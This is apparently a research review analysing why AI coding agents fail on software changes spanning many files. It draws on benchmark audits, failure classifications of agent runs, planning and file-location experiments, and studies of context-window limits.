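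The paper then added to the regression how well other AI systems had done on each task, the agent's running time, and its number of model calls. With these included, patch size no longer had a statistically significant relationship with success. This suggests that large patches are mostly a sign of tasks that are hard for AI systems in general.

The adjustment may remove too much, however. If spread makes a task harder for every agent, the other systems' results already include its effect, so adjusting for them would make spread seem to matter little even if it were a cause. The regression can show only that patch size added little information about Bahrami and colleagues' agent beyond what the other systems' results provided. They warn against interpreting the coefficients as causal.

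The regression is also weak evidence about large changes, because most of the patches were tiny, with a median of three added lines for solved tasks and eight for unsolved ones. It uses the line count of the agent's own patch, which may be higher when the agent gets stuck. A measure of difficulty that doesn't come from other agents, such as human working time, would be a better control. It would still be imperfect because developers also spend time searching through files, and adjusting for their working time could remove part of the effect of the number of files.

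Some very small tasks are hard. Mehtiyev and Assunção found 12 tasks that none of the 19 agents solved, even though each reference patch changes only two to eight lines in one file. Human annotators had estimated that four of the 12 would take less than 15 minutes and the rest less than an hour. The researchers compared these tasks with 25 that every agent solved and that had similarly small patches. The unsolved tasks had twice as many fail-to-pass tests, averaging 2.4 against 1.2.

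That difference disappeared among the smallest patches, and three of the 12 unsolved tasks have only one such test, so test count isn't the whole explanation either. But tasks like these lower single-file scores. If many of the remaining failures on SWE-bench Verified are of this kind, the gap between single-file and multi-file success will understate the effect of size.

### Budgets and missing requirements

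SWE-Bench Pro's breakdown by file count comes from runs with a $2 limit on each attempt. GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the tasks in those runs, compared with 41.8% in the main evaluation. Deng and colleagues give a maximum of 50 turns for both and mention no difference other than the cost limit. Other details may have changed too, since the main table includes models released after the date the paper gives for its settings.

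The limit didn't affect all models equally. GPT-5 was eight percentage points ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 with the limit and one point behind without it. The limit probably reduced success most on large changes, but the main evaluation isn't broken down by file count, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Deng and colleagues also removed the added requirements and function names from the task descriptions, leaving only a statement of the problem. GPT-5's success rate fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and that of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. The researchers attribute this to the tests, which accept only a narrow set of solutions and reject other correct ones.

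One of their tasks shows what information can be missing. Open Library, a website with a page for every book, needed to fall back on Google Books when its usual sources had no record of a book. The problem statement explains this in general terms. The requirements add that a function must be named `stage_from_google_books`, and that if Google returns more than one match, the program must log a warning and skip the book. They also list four files that need changes and describe the change in each.

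So in this task, the requirements protect agents from narrow tests and also specify where to work and what the code in each place has to do. Some of the fall to 8.4% may come from agents missing some of these places without the requirements. One could check this by restoring only the function names, then only the file locations, and comparing the results for small and large changes.

### Faulty tests

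Tests sometimes reject correct code, so a failed task doesn't always mean the agent made a mistake. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 tasks (59.4%).

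In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow, requiring details of one particular solution. One task is to make Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, include type information in its diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name not given in the task description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.

In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the task description didn't ask for. For example, one pull request to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three separate problems. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three. This fault seems especially likely in large changes, because developers often address several issues in one pull request. An agent that does exactly what the description says will then write a smaller patch than the reference and fail, which looks like an incomplete multi-file change.

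OpenAI later recommended SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by software engineers found 249. Some task descriptions were misleading or left out something the tests required. But some tests checked too little, so incomplete solutions could pass. The engineers selected this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark.

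These faults bias the results in opposite directions. Narrow and wide tests probably make agents look worse on large changes than they are, while tests that check too little can pass a change that is missing an edit. OpenAI doesn't break down either audit by number of files, so it's unclear which bias is larger. Claude Opus 5 solved nearly every task in the repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro, which suggests that by late 2026 a strong model's failures on the original were mostly due to faults in the benchmark.

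Faulty tests compound like faulty edits. If each test had a 1% chance of being unfair, a task with 10 tests would have a 10% chance of containing at least one unfair test, and a task with 37 would have a 31% chance. Wang and colleagues found that in 16 of WideSWE's 120 tasks, the original tests checked for something the request didn't include. For Nextcloud's calendar, the tests required three extra preset reminder times that the developers happened to add.

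But large changes remain hard even when the tests have been carefully reviewed. Shi and colleagues removed narrow and wide tests from SWE-Bench ProMax and rewrote every description to specify the whole refactoring, but the best model they tested, from the winter of 2025–26, solved only 41.2% of the tasks. Faulty tests therefore probably don't explain most of those failures.

### Better measures of spread

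File count treats a file with 100 changed lines and a file with one changed line as equal. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, use several other measures. One is entropy, which describes how evenly a patch divides its changed lines among its files. If a patch touches $n$ files and file number $i$ holds a share $s_i$ of the changed lines, its entropy is

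$$H = \frac{s_1 \log_2 (1/s_1) + \dots + s_n \log_2 (1/s_n)}{\log_2 n}$$

A patch that splits its lines equally between two files scores 1, and one that splits them 90 to 10 scores 0.47. Single-file patches count as 0. Because the formula divides by $\log_2 n$, a patch spread evenly over ten files also scores 1, so readers need the file count to interpret the entropy. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy without that division gives an effective number of files, which is 10 for the even ten-file patch and 1.4 for the 90–10 patch.

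A second measure, radius, is the share of the repository's folders that contain a changed file, either directly or in a subfolder. Fan-in measures how much other code imports the modules the patch changes, and fan-out measures how much code those modules import. When fan-in is high, many other places could need to change, but possibly none do.

Shayanfar and colleagues compared these measures with the results of 14,922 attempts by six combinations of model and scaffold on 2,487 Python tasks. Solved tasks tended to have lower entropy, radius, fan-in and fan-out. Of the seven properties of the reference patch they examined, entropy had the strongest association with the outcome in all six combinations, ranging from 0.23 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1.

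Like the raw declines, these associations combine tasks from five benchmarks with different projects, descriptions and rules for choosing tasks, and the researchers didn't adjust for these differences. Entropy is 0 for every single-file patch, and most patches in the two bug-fixing benchmarks change only one file, so part of entropy's association with success may reflect differences between bug fixes and new features.

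None of these measures counts the places that have to agree. When the shop moves its prices to cents, the monthly report may need only a one-line edit, which adds little to entropy, and no import connects the report to the checkout. A more direct measure would be to undo the reference patch's edits in one file at a time and count the files for which this makes a required test fail. This would leave out tidying the developers did along the way, but it would still miss files the tests don't cover and describe the developers' design rather than every possible solution.

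### Holding the task fixed

A second test by Wang and colleagues comes closest to a controlled experiment. They ran GPT-5.6-sol in Codex on 89 WideSWE tasks in two ways, using the same request. In the joint version, one attempt covered all the repositories. In the separate version, the agent made one attempt for each repository that needed changes, with access to only that repository.

Working across repositories doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, because the agent did no better when it attempted them separately. It completed 61.8% of the repositories in the joint version and 60.7% in the separate one. It solved 36 whole tasks jointly and 32 separately, even though the separate version used about three times as many calls to the model.

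The totals are similar because two opposite effects nearly cancelled out. The separate attempts completed 17 repositories that had failed in the joint version. The agent hadn't edited twelve of these at all when it worked jointly, so it had left out work it was able to do. But the separate attempts also failed on 19 repositories that the joint version had completed, in some cases because the agent could no longer look up how the other repository worked. Some of these reversals are probably chance, since there was only one attempt of each kind.

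The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of spread. Placing the agent in a repository reveals that something there has to change, and each separate attempt also had a full budget. So the 12 recovered repositories could be due to the extra information or budget as much as to the smaller scope.

A cleaner experiment would keep the change the same and vary how many files it spans. Moving functions between files doesn't alter what the program does, so researchers could prepare versions of a program in which the same ten edits fall in one file or in ten. They could separately vary whether those edits have to be consistent with each other.

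| | Ten unrelated edits | Ten edits that must agree |
|---|---|---|
| **All in one file** | Ten small fixes, side by side | One new format, used in ten neighbouring functions |
| **Spread over ten files** | The same fixes, one per file | The same format, with one function per file |

All four versions would need the same number of changed lines and tests and the same budget, and the task description shouldn't list the files. Comparing the rows would show how much spreading the edits out lowers the success rate, and comparing the columns would show the effect of requiring the edits to agree. If only the bottom right version did badly, the combination would be causing the difficulty. The researchers should also score each edit separately, to tell whether the chance of failure just compounds over many edits or each edit is less likely to succeed. They would need private code, since a model might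 have memorized the layout of a public project.

The experiment would need about 390 independent attempts per version to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50%. Using the same changes in all four versions would reduce that number, but repeating a few tasks many times wouldn't make up for having too few different ones.

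## Where in the work do agents go wrong, and is planning to blame?

When the strongest agents fail, they have usually edited every repository that needs a change, but the edited code does the wrong thing. Poor planning, meaning losing track of known work, accounts for about half of one model's failures on WideSWE and less than a tenth of every other model's. A correct plan raises success on long tasks, but retries with test results raise it almost as much.

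### Sorting the failed runs

Wang and colleagues sorted all the failed WideSWE runs into three groups. In the first, the agent failed to recognise a place that had to change. In the second, it recognised the place but never delivered the change. In the third, it changed every place but still got the behaviour wrong.

The researchers looked at the final edits first. If the agent had made substantive changes in every repository that needed them, they classified the failure as wrong behaviour. Otherwise they read the trajectory, the full record of what the agent read, wrote and ran. They recorded a missed place if the agent never identified a necessary change, or inspected the code and wrongly decided it needed no change. They recorded undone work if the agent had identified the change or diagnosed the defect but made no edit. Two of the researchers classified the runs independently and agreed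 on 91.2% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.86.

| Model and scaffold | Failed tasks | Missed a place | Left known work undone | Edited every repository, wrong behaviour | Success rate when every repository was edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, Codex CLI | 69 | 37.7% | 2.9% | 59.4% | 55% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, Claude Code | 75 | 21.3% | 5.3% | 73.3% | 45% |
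| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 78 | 25.6% | 6.4% | 67.9% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Code | 81 | 30.9% | 1.2% | 67.9% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Code | 88 | 30.7% | 8.0% | 61.4% | 37% |
| GLM 5.3, Claude Code | 96 | 30.2% | 9.4% | 60.4% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Code | 107 | 37.4% | 52.3% | 10.3% | 54% |

The last column follows from the other figures. GPT-5.6-sol in Codex edited every necessary repository in 92 of the 120 tasks and solved 51 of those. At that rate, it would fail about 45% of the tasks even if it never overlooked a repository or stopped early.

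These rules apply to whole repositories, which makes wrong behaviour look more common than it is. If an agent edits a repository but misses a place in it, or leaves known work there undone, the run counts as wrong behaviour. In one task, Sentry's Python and Ruby toolkits had to preserve labels that other software attaches to a message. The agent fixed the Ruby code and part of the Python code but missed the Python code for Celery, a job-queuing system, so that code still overwrote the labels. The true shares of missed places and undone work are therefore higher than the table shows, by an unknown amount.

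### Places the agent missed

GPT-5.6-sol in Codex missed a place that needed changing in 26 of its 69 failures. One of these tasks required Sentry's Go, Python and Ruby toolkits to follow a new policy. The agent wrote that the target was the Go toolkit and later read the Python code only as a reference. Its Go code passed all 14 tests of the new behaviour, but the Python toolkit failed all 22 of its tests and the Ruby toolkit failed all 13.

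In another task, the agent did look in the right place. Swagger, a set of tools for documenting web services, was mishandling lists in requests. The agent read the code in Swagger's library that prepares these lists, concluded that it already worked, and fixed only the user interface. But another code path in the library still mishandled lists, and the library failed all five of its tests.

A better plan could have prevented the Sentry failure, since a list of the three toolkits would have shown that two were still untouched. It would have helped less with the Swagger failure, where the agent considered the library but misjudged what the code did.

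### Known work left undone

Gemini 3.8 Flash left known work undone in 56 of its 107 failures. In 46 of those, it never got past investigating, planning a solution or making preparatory checks. In the other ten, it began the work in some repositories and left the rest.

One task involved Elastic Agent, a program that collects data from computers, and Fleet Server, which manages Elastic Agent installations. Elastic Agent had to start compressing the requests it sends, and Fleet Server had to accept them. Gemini planned both changes, then made 113 calls to read or search files without implementing either. Given the same scaffold and task, Claude Opus 5 wrote both sides, checked that compressed and uncompressed requests had the same effect, and passed every test of the new behaviour.

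Gemini also stopped sooner on the larger tasks. It averaged 114 model calls on features and 178 on bug fixes, and solved none of the features. Every other combination made more calls on features than on bug fixes, as one would expect since features require larger changes.

Gemini solved 13 of the 24 tasks in which it edited every repository, about the same rate as the best combination. All 13 were bug fixes, so they were probably easier than average. Still, its main weakness on this benchmark seems to be turning a plan into edits. The scaffold may contribute to that weakness, and it may also contribute to Gemini's better results on Real-SWE.

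*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) reports similar trouble in an older Gemini model, 3.1 Pro Preview, which skipped or merged steps, got into loops of failed edits and often finished only part of a job. This is weak evidence, because a language model wrote the reviews behind these findings and the tasks weren't chosen for spanning many files.

Other models seldom left known work undone. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in one task, where it planned changes to two repositories early on, made 769 calls to the model and never touched the second repository. GPT-5.6-sol in Codex had only two such failures. Wang and colleagues describe two runs in which an agent failed this way. In one, the agent wrote that the fault was in code for the game engine Godot that calls a second library, but it changed only the second library. In the other, it recognised that two libraries of web page components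 needed repairs, fixed one, got its tests working and stopped.

### Every repository edited, but the behaviour is wrong

A task at Sentry shows how this kind of failure can get past an agent's own tests. When a Java program crashes, a Sentry service called Symbolicator translates the scrambled names in the crash report into readable ones. The task was to include the exception, the error that caused the crash, as a structured value with a type and an optional module. GPT-5.6-sol in Codex instead changed both the sender and the receiver to use a plain string holding the exception's name.

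The agent's tests had the same mistake. A helper left the new field at its default value, and a separate test supplied a string. All 18 tests passed in the agent's local Symbolicator run. The hidden tests sent a structured value, which Symbolicator rejected because it required a string. Symbolicator passed only one of its six tests of the new behaviour, although the other two repositories in the task passed all of theirs.

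The sender and receiver were consistent with each other, so a check for mismatched edits would have found nothing. It is as if the shop's owner had asked for cents, but the checkout and monthly report had both stayed in dollars, and the new tests were written in dollars too. A plan listing every place to edit wouldn't have helped either, because the agent edited them all.

Other errors are narrower. In the task that added a setting to Sentry's PHP toolkit, DeepSeek V4 Pro edited the toolkit and both add-ons, but its Symfony add-on rejected the empty value that the request allowed. The task failed because the Symfony add-on passed only 22 of 24 tests, though the other two repositories passed all of theirs. In a different Symfony task, the agent connected existing code to a new component but let the component's own error messages through, which would have broken programs that relied on the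 old ones.

Agents make similar mistakes on changes to a single file. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined the best agent's attempt at each of the 12 small tasks that none of their 19 agents solved. The agent found the right file in all 12 tasks and edited it in ten. They attribute ten of the failures to poor judgement about where in the program's design to intervene or how far the fix should reach.

For example, the plotting library Matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution on some high-density screens. It also saved the doubled value with the figure, so the value doubled again each time someone saved and reopened the figure. The developers fixed this with three lines in one file that restore the original value before saving. The best agent changed the wrong part of the program, editing four other files to stop the doubling on screen.

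### Do agents stop short on large refactorings?

Shi and colleagues give planning a larger role in these failures. They compared how many files Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 changed on SWE-Bench ProMax with how many the human developers changed. The distributions nearly match up to about five files and then diverge. About 90% of the developers' patches change at most 20 files, while about 90% of each agent's patches change at most 10.

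Failed attempts took more rounds than successful ones. Shi and colleagues describe agents that updated the central files of a refactoring but missed outlying call sites, settings, documentation and test files. Some agents kept reading the same files, making edits, failing tests and undoing the edits. The researchers conclude that agents are limited mainly by their difficulty keeping a coherent plan across many files, rather than by their reasoning ability.

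About 50 of the developers' 170 reference patches change more than ten files, but each agent changed more than ten on only about 17 tasks. So on at least about 30 tasks, each agent changed ten files or fewer where the developers changed more.

It is less clear that the missing files caused the failures. The distributions combine solved and failed tasks and don't compare each agent's patch with the reference patch for the same task. Some of the missing files are documentation, which the tests may not check. A smaller patch can also be correct, as some single-file solutions on SWE-bench Verified were.

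The extra rounds are also weak evidence, because hard tasks take longer and fail more often whether or not the agent loses track of what it is doing.

Even if missing files caused many of the failures, poor planning might not be the reason. Shi and colleagues argue that the agents had no trouble finding the right files because they often edited the central ones, but an agent can do that without knowing about the outlying ones. WideSWE distinguishes places the agents missed from known work they left undone, and all the agents except Gemini missed places far more often.

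The comparison also covers only two of the six models. A more direct check would apply the developers' edits to only the files an agent had skipped, then rerun the tests. If a failed task then passed, the omission was the cause. The trajectory would show whether the agent had known about those files.

### Failure categories from 2025

In 2025, strong models often failed for more basic reasons. Deng and colleagues had GPT-5 read the last 20 turns of each failed SWE-Bench Pro attempt and assign it one failure category. The shares below come from their counts.

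| Cause of failure, as judged by GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or incomplete solution | 37% | 11% | 11% |
| Syntax error | 23% | 8% | 3% |
| Misuse of tools | 18% | 70% | 5% |
| Ran out of context | 7% | 2% | 32% |
| Stuck in a loop | 1% | 1% | 19% |
| Other | 14% | 9% | 29% |

Claude Sonnet 4 ran out of context in 171 of its 533 failures, or 32%, although the paper's text gives 35.6%. It also got stuck in a loop in 101 of them, typically reading and searching files without starting on a change. Loops were rare for the other two models. GPT-5 mostly failed by misusing its tools.

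The judge attributed fewer than 4% of each model's failures to the choice of file. Agents may have missed places that needed changes more often than that, because an incomplete patch counts as a wrong solution. The judge also saw only the end of each attempt, so it could easily overlook a change that the agent had planned early on and never made.

These figures are rough for two other reasons. The "other" category includes attempts that hit the $2 spending limit, and the counts include 789 failures for GPT-4o on a benchmark with 731 public tasks, which is an unexplained error.

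### How much does planning explain?

If poor planning were the main problem, agents would often write down a necessary change and then not make it. They would stop before finishing the work, or keep making edits and undoing them.

Gemini 3.8 Flash leaves out known work and stops early. Claude Sonnet 4's attempts from 2025 contain loops. Shi and colleagues also found loops in the trajectories they read, and they give Qwen3.5 as an extreme case of exploring without progress. Qwen3.5 took the most steps of any model in both scaffolds, about 155 and 141 per task, but never had the highest score.

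GPT-5.6-sol in Codex shows little of this. It left a repository it knew about untouched in only two of its 69 failures. Even on three-repository tasks, which had the longest lists of repositories, it edited all three in seven of its eight failures. When it worked on one repository at a time, which left much less to keep track of, it fixed only five of the 53 repositories it had edited unsuccessfully before.

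Planning could also mean working out at the start everything that has to change. The 26 failures with missed places might then count too, which would raise planning's share to 28 of the 69 failures, or 41%. But this stretches the term, because it would include the Swagger failure, which came from a mistaken belief about what the code did.

Some evidence suggests that preparation matters. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that agents that waited longer before their first edit tended to solve more tasks, with a correlation of 0.68 across the 19 agents. Stronger models may both wait longer and solve more tasks, so the delay may not be the cause. They also found that the agents they examined closely didn't prepare more for larger changes. Claude Sonnet 4 in OpenHands made its first edit around step nine or ten regardless of patch size, and Claude 3 Opus began editing immediately. Failing to prepare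 more for large changes could hurt performance on them, but these models are at least a year old and most of the tasks involved one file.

### Giving agents a plan

Experiments that give agents a correct plan test more directly whether planning is to blame. *LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 tasks that would take an expert more than 16 hours each on average, in projects averaging 104 files. In one condition, the agent received a plan of the main steps without specific code. In another, it received no plan but could try three times, with test results after each attempt.

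| What the agent received | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements only | 15.0% | 16.7% |
| Test results between attempts | 40.0% | 55.0% |
| A plan | 41.7% | 58.3% |
| A plan, and human guidance when asked | 50.0% | 61.7% |

The plan roughly tripled the success rate. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 took about 15 minutes per task, compared with 44 when retrying. Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that planning is a key bottleneck.

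But test results helped almost as much, and they show the agent what is still wrong without giving it a plan. Whoever wrote the plans presumably also knew a working solution, so a plan could contain facts about the program as well as an order of work. Even with a plan, Claude Opus 4.6 failed in about 42% of its attempts and GPT-5.3-Codex in 58%. With only 20 tasks, none of these rates is precise.

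Without help, Claude Opus 4.6 completed less than 30% of the required steps in 38% of its attempts, and at least 80% but not all of the steps in only 12%. More attempts should have come close if agents mostly forgot a few items near the end. But later steps often depended on earlier ones, so an early mistake could block work that the agent would otherwise have finished.

An agent also has to follow the plan. *From Plan to Action* (2026) examined 21,120 trajectories of agents given different plans in their standing instructions. The plans affected success, but agents often didn't follow them. Supplying a plan therefore tests both the plan's quality and the agent's ability to follow it.

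### Giving agents the places to edit

A list of places to edit should keep agents from missing any, but it doesn't explain what the code has to do. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared this help with other kinds in *ORACLE-SWE*. In separate runs, they gave agents the exact files, functions and lines that the developers had changed, the tests of the new behaviour, the chain of function calls leading to the fault, or the functions that the solution uses.

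On SWE-Bench Pro and another recent benchmark, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved most when given the tests of the new behaviour. Exact edit locations helped less than the tests, the chain of calls or the functions, even though agents asked to find the locations themselves named only 75% of the correct files. This ranking was the same for bug fixes, new features and refactorings.

Li and colleagues replaced the tests with a plain-language summary of the required behaviour to check whether the tests helped mainly by giving away details such as function names. The benefit fell by only 4%. These agents apparently needed to know what the code should do more than where to put it, which fits the large share of wrong behaviour in WideSWE. But the results aren't broken down by number of files, so knowing where to put the code may matter more on the largest changes.

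Newer models gain little from a list of the correct files. In *Skip the Compressor* (2026), giving GPT-5.6 the correct files instead of letting it choose raised its success rate from 43.7% to 49.4%. Claude Opus 5 solved no more tasks with the correct files than with files it chose itself. On the mobile apps, too, a list of files made hardly any difference when a change involved more than one file.

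A cleaner test of planning would give the agent no new information. The scaffold could save each change the agent says is necessary, then show the agent that list before the run ends. On WideSWE, this reminder might prevent many of the 56 failures in which Gemini 3.8 Flash left work undone. For GPT-5.6-sol in Codex, it could prevent the two failures in which the agent left out a repository it knew about, plus any in which it left out known work inside a repository it had edited.

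## Is the context window the limit?

Context window size is probably no longer the main limit on multi-file changes. The code that a typical change depends on takes up a small part of a 2026 model's window, even when the whole program is too large to fit. Models from 2025 fixed fewer bugs when their prompts were longer, but it isn't clear how far this still holds. The explanation with the best experimental support is that agents write edits without a fact they need because they never read the code that contains it. But agents also fail when they have the facts they need, so missing facts explain only part of the problem.

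People who blame limited context may mean any of three problems, and a larger window helps with only the first. The code may not fit in the window. The model may make poor use of text far from the point where it is working, in which case a shorter prompt would help more. Or a necessary fact may never have entered the window, in which case the agent has to search better.

### Does the code fit?

Developers measure context windows in tokens, fragments of text that average about four characters in English. *ChainSWE* (2026) lists windows of one million tokens for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 200,000 for the older Claude Opus 4.5. The repositories in SWE-bench average 438,000 lines, according to *Skip the Compressor*. At about ten tokens per line, the average repository has more than four million tokens, too many for any of these windows.

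An agent doesn't need the whole repository to change a few files. For *ContextBench* (2026), experts marked the code needed to solve 1,136 tasks, chosen partly for their difficulty and widely scattered edits. The marked code averaged four files and 460 lines per task, or about 5,000 tokens. Complete files take more room, but still not much. Sam-Bodden's *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (2026) reports that the files developers changed in multi-file tasks from SWE-bench Verified total about 25,000 tokens per task on average.

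Most of those tasks involve only two or three files. *LongCodeBench* (Rando, Kyuragi and colleagues, 2025) fitted about 200 files into prompts of a million tokens, which gives a rough estimate for larger changes. At that rate, the 13 files in the median WideSWE change would take about 65,000 tokens. F Prime's 244 files would not fit in a million tokens, but an agent doesn't need to see them all at once to make a repeated edit like that one.

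The window also has to hold what the agent has already read and its test results. Claude Sonnet 4 ran out of context in about a third of its SWE-Bench Pro failures in 2025. But GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 rarely ran out on the same tasks, so task size can't have been the only reason.

An agent can process many tokens without filling its context window. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, ran six combinations of model and scaffold on tasks of three sizes, and every attempt passed every test. Total tokens processed ranged from about 294,000 to 3.75 million, because a scaffold resends the conversation with each call and some agents made many more calls than others. The peak amount of text in the window varied less than twofold.

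### Do models use distant text poorly?

The best-known evidence on long prompts in code comes from Rando and colleagues (2025), who gave models a bug report, the files developers had changed to fix the bug, and enough randomly chosen files from the same repository to reach a set length. The models had to write the fix in one attempt, without running tests. In a separate task, models answered multiple-choice questions about a repository.

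| Prompt length in tokens | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, bugs fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, bugs fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 29% | 23% | 75% |
| 64,000 | 19% | 25% | 71% |
| 128,000 | 15% | 22% | 72% |
| 256,000 | 3% | 24% | 68% |
| 512,000 | – | 12% | 68% |
| 1,000,000 | – | 7% | 70% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet got worse at fixing bugs with each increase in prompt length, while Gemini 2.5 Pro held steady up to 256,000 tokens and then declined. Gemini got only slightly worse at answering questions, which suggests that long prompts interfere more with writing a correct edit than with finding information. But the mix of projects also changed with length, from twelve repositories at the shortest to seven at the longest, so some of the decline may come from harder bugs.

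In *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026) put every file that needed changes into a 64,000-token prompt. Qwen3-Coder-30B fixed 7 of 100 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, and GPT-5-nano fixed none. When GPT-5-nano worked as an agent, in conversations that mostly stayed under 30,000 tokens, it fixed 31%.

This comparison changes both the length of the context and the model's chance to retry. Many of the one-shot patches failed because they gave wrong line numbers or named files that didn't exist, and an agent would have seen the error and tried again. Raju and colleagues didn't report one-shot results for short prompts, which would have separated the effect of length from the effect of retrying. They also tested only small models in this way. They found that their agents' failed attempts were longer than the successful ones, but noted that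 harder bugs could also explain this.

*WitnessGym* (2026) reports a similar decline for a newer model. Agents had to write a test that exposes a planted bug, a check whose condition had been reversed. The researchers grouped 400 cases by the length of the execution context, roughly the code that runs on the way to the bug. Codex with GPT-5.4 succeeded in 80% of the cases with short contexts and 52% of those with long ones. The success rate of Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell by 36 percentage points.

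Prompt length is unlikely to be the whole explanation here. Success also fell when the agent was given no execution context and had to work it out itself. Bugs with longer contexts involve more steps and dependencies, so they are probably harder to expose however the agent gets the information.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a model may find a single fact in 128,000 tokens but handle much less text when an edit depends on relationships among several files. It cites LongCodeU, a 2025 benchmark on which nine models got substantially worse at understanding code beyond 32,000 tokens, even though their context windows held at least 128,000. It also warns that the length at which performance drops can change with each new model. A controlled test would give a current model the same bug and the same necessary files, vary only the amount of irrelevant code around them,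 and repeat each run several times.

### A formula for missing facts

Mohammadi and colleagues start from coupled facts, which must all be right together for a change to work. These can be function names, settings, expected test results or written rules, and they can be coupled even when their files don't import one another.

An agent can get a fact from its context, because it read the relevant file or the scaffold supplied it. The model may also remember the fact from its training. The researchers call the number of facts that an edit needs and that neither source provides its coherence debt:

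$$\text{coherence debt} = |N \setminus (C \cup M)|$$

Here $N$ is the set of facts needed for the edit, $C$ is the set of facts in the agent's context at the time of the edit, and $M$ is the set of facts in the model's memory. The formula gives the number of needed facts that are in neither $C$ nor $M$.

Suppose the agent converting the shop's prices to cents has read the database model and the monthly report, but not the checkout. It is about to edit the report, which adds up the "price" values in the checkout's messages.

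| Fact that the edit needs | Does the agent have it? |
|---|---|
| The database now stores prices in cents | Yes, from reading the database model |
| The report has to show dollars | Yes, from reading the report |
| A dollar is 100 cents | Yes, from the model's memory |
| The checkout puts the stored price in its message unchanged | No, only the checkout's code shows this |

The edit needs four facts and the agent has three, so the debt is 1. The agent may guess that it should divide the total by 100, and the guess may be right. But if the checkout converts prices back to dollars before sending them, the report will show $400 for a month that brought in $40,000. Reading the checkout's code would bring the debt to zero.

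The formula only covers edits that the agent makes, so if the agent never discovers the report, there is no report edit to measure. The missing fact then has to count against the checkout edit, because anyone who changes a message's contents needs to know which programs read it. This matters because overlooking places that need edits is a common cause of failure in WideSWE.

The facts an agent needs also depend on the design it chooses. If the checkout converts prices back to dollars, the report doesn't need an edit. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how much information anyone can give the agent in advance, since it often settles on a design only as it works.

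### What happens when facts are missing

To control what models could remember, Mohammadi and colleagues invented four programming libraries and wrote a migration from version 1 to version 2 of each. Each migration involved three files and 12 requirements that a program could check. In one condition, the model got a description of the change but no files or tools, and none of the 154 attempts met any of the requirements. In the other condition, the prompt also contained the library's change log and the source files, and 299 of 300 attempts met at least 9 of the 12 requirements.

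The two results use different standards. By the stricter one, complete migrations rose from 0 of 154 to 213 of 300 (71%), so more than a quarter of the attempts fell short even with the exact rules in the prompt. The researchers treat the comparison mainly as a check on their method, because a model can hardly follow invented rules it was never given.

The researchers also tested how much models can do from memory, without reading the code. Pydantic is a popular Python library for checking data, and models' training data probably includes a lot of code that uses it. When models were asked to migrate two applications to its newer version without seeing any files, 32 of 36 attempts passed the same 53 of 79 tests. When the researchers renamed everything in the library, 66 of 70 attempts passed the same 24 tests. Models from different companies had memorized much the same things and failed in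 the same places once the names changed.

In a third experiment, the researchers built a task from eight groups of files, each of which depended on a secret number stored in a separate file. Four tests that the agent couldn't see checked each group. The researchers then removed some of the numbers, either by deleting the file or by replacing its contents with filler of the same length.

| Facts withheld | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
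|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed, median of six attempts | 32 | 24 | 16 | 8 | 0 |

Each missing fact caused exactly the four tests that depended on it to fail. Using more tokens didn't help. In a related run, five combinations of model and scaffold each passed 50% to 53% of the tests when half the facts were withheld, even though their token use with all the facts present had differed more than twelvefold.

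The straight line is due in large part to the design. The eight groups didn't depend on one another, so a missing number in one couldn't affect the others. In real changes, the parts often do depend on one another. An agent that wrongly believes the shop's database still stores dollars would get the web page, the checkout and the report all wrong. And under all-or-nothing scoring, one missing fact is enough to fail the task.

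### Does distance matter if the fact is there?

In the distance test, Mohammadi and colleagues put the secret number in the prompt, followed it with irrelevant text, and then gave the instruction that required the number. Claude Sonnet, working as an agent, solved all 24 cases at every distance up to 128,000 characters and none when the number was missing. DeepSeek and Qwen models without tools also solved every case at distances up to 200,000 characters.

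These distances are fairly short. At four characters per token, 128,000 characters is about 32,000 tokens. LongCodeU's decline only begins at that length, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's bug fixing collapsed at eight times that length. The task is also easy, since the model only has to find one number and use it. Every score was 100%, so a small effect of distance could not have shown up. In a harder version that required arithmetic with the number, Qwen solved only 8% to 19% of the cases, but again there was no downward trend as distance grew.

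In a separate experiment with longer contexts, the agent read sixteen coding rules once and then worked through up to 96 unrelated tasks, given one at a time. The conversation grew to about 140,000 tokens. In all seven runs, the agent followed every rule throughout without rereading them. This is better evidence that agents can keep using old information, but the agent's own earlier code also followed the rules, so it may have copied recent examples rather than remembered the original list.

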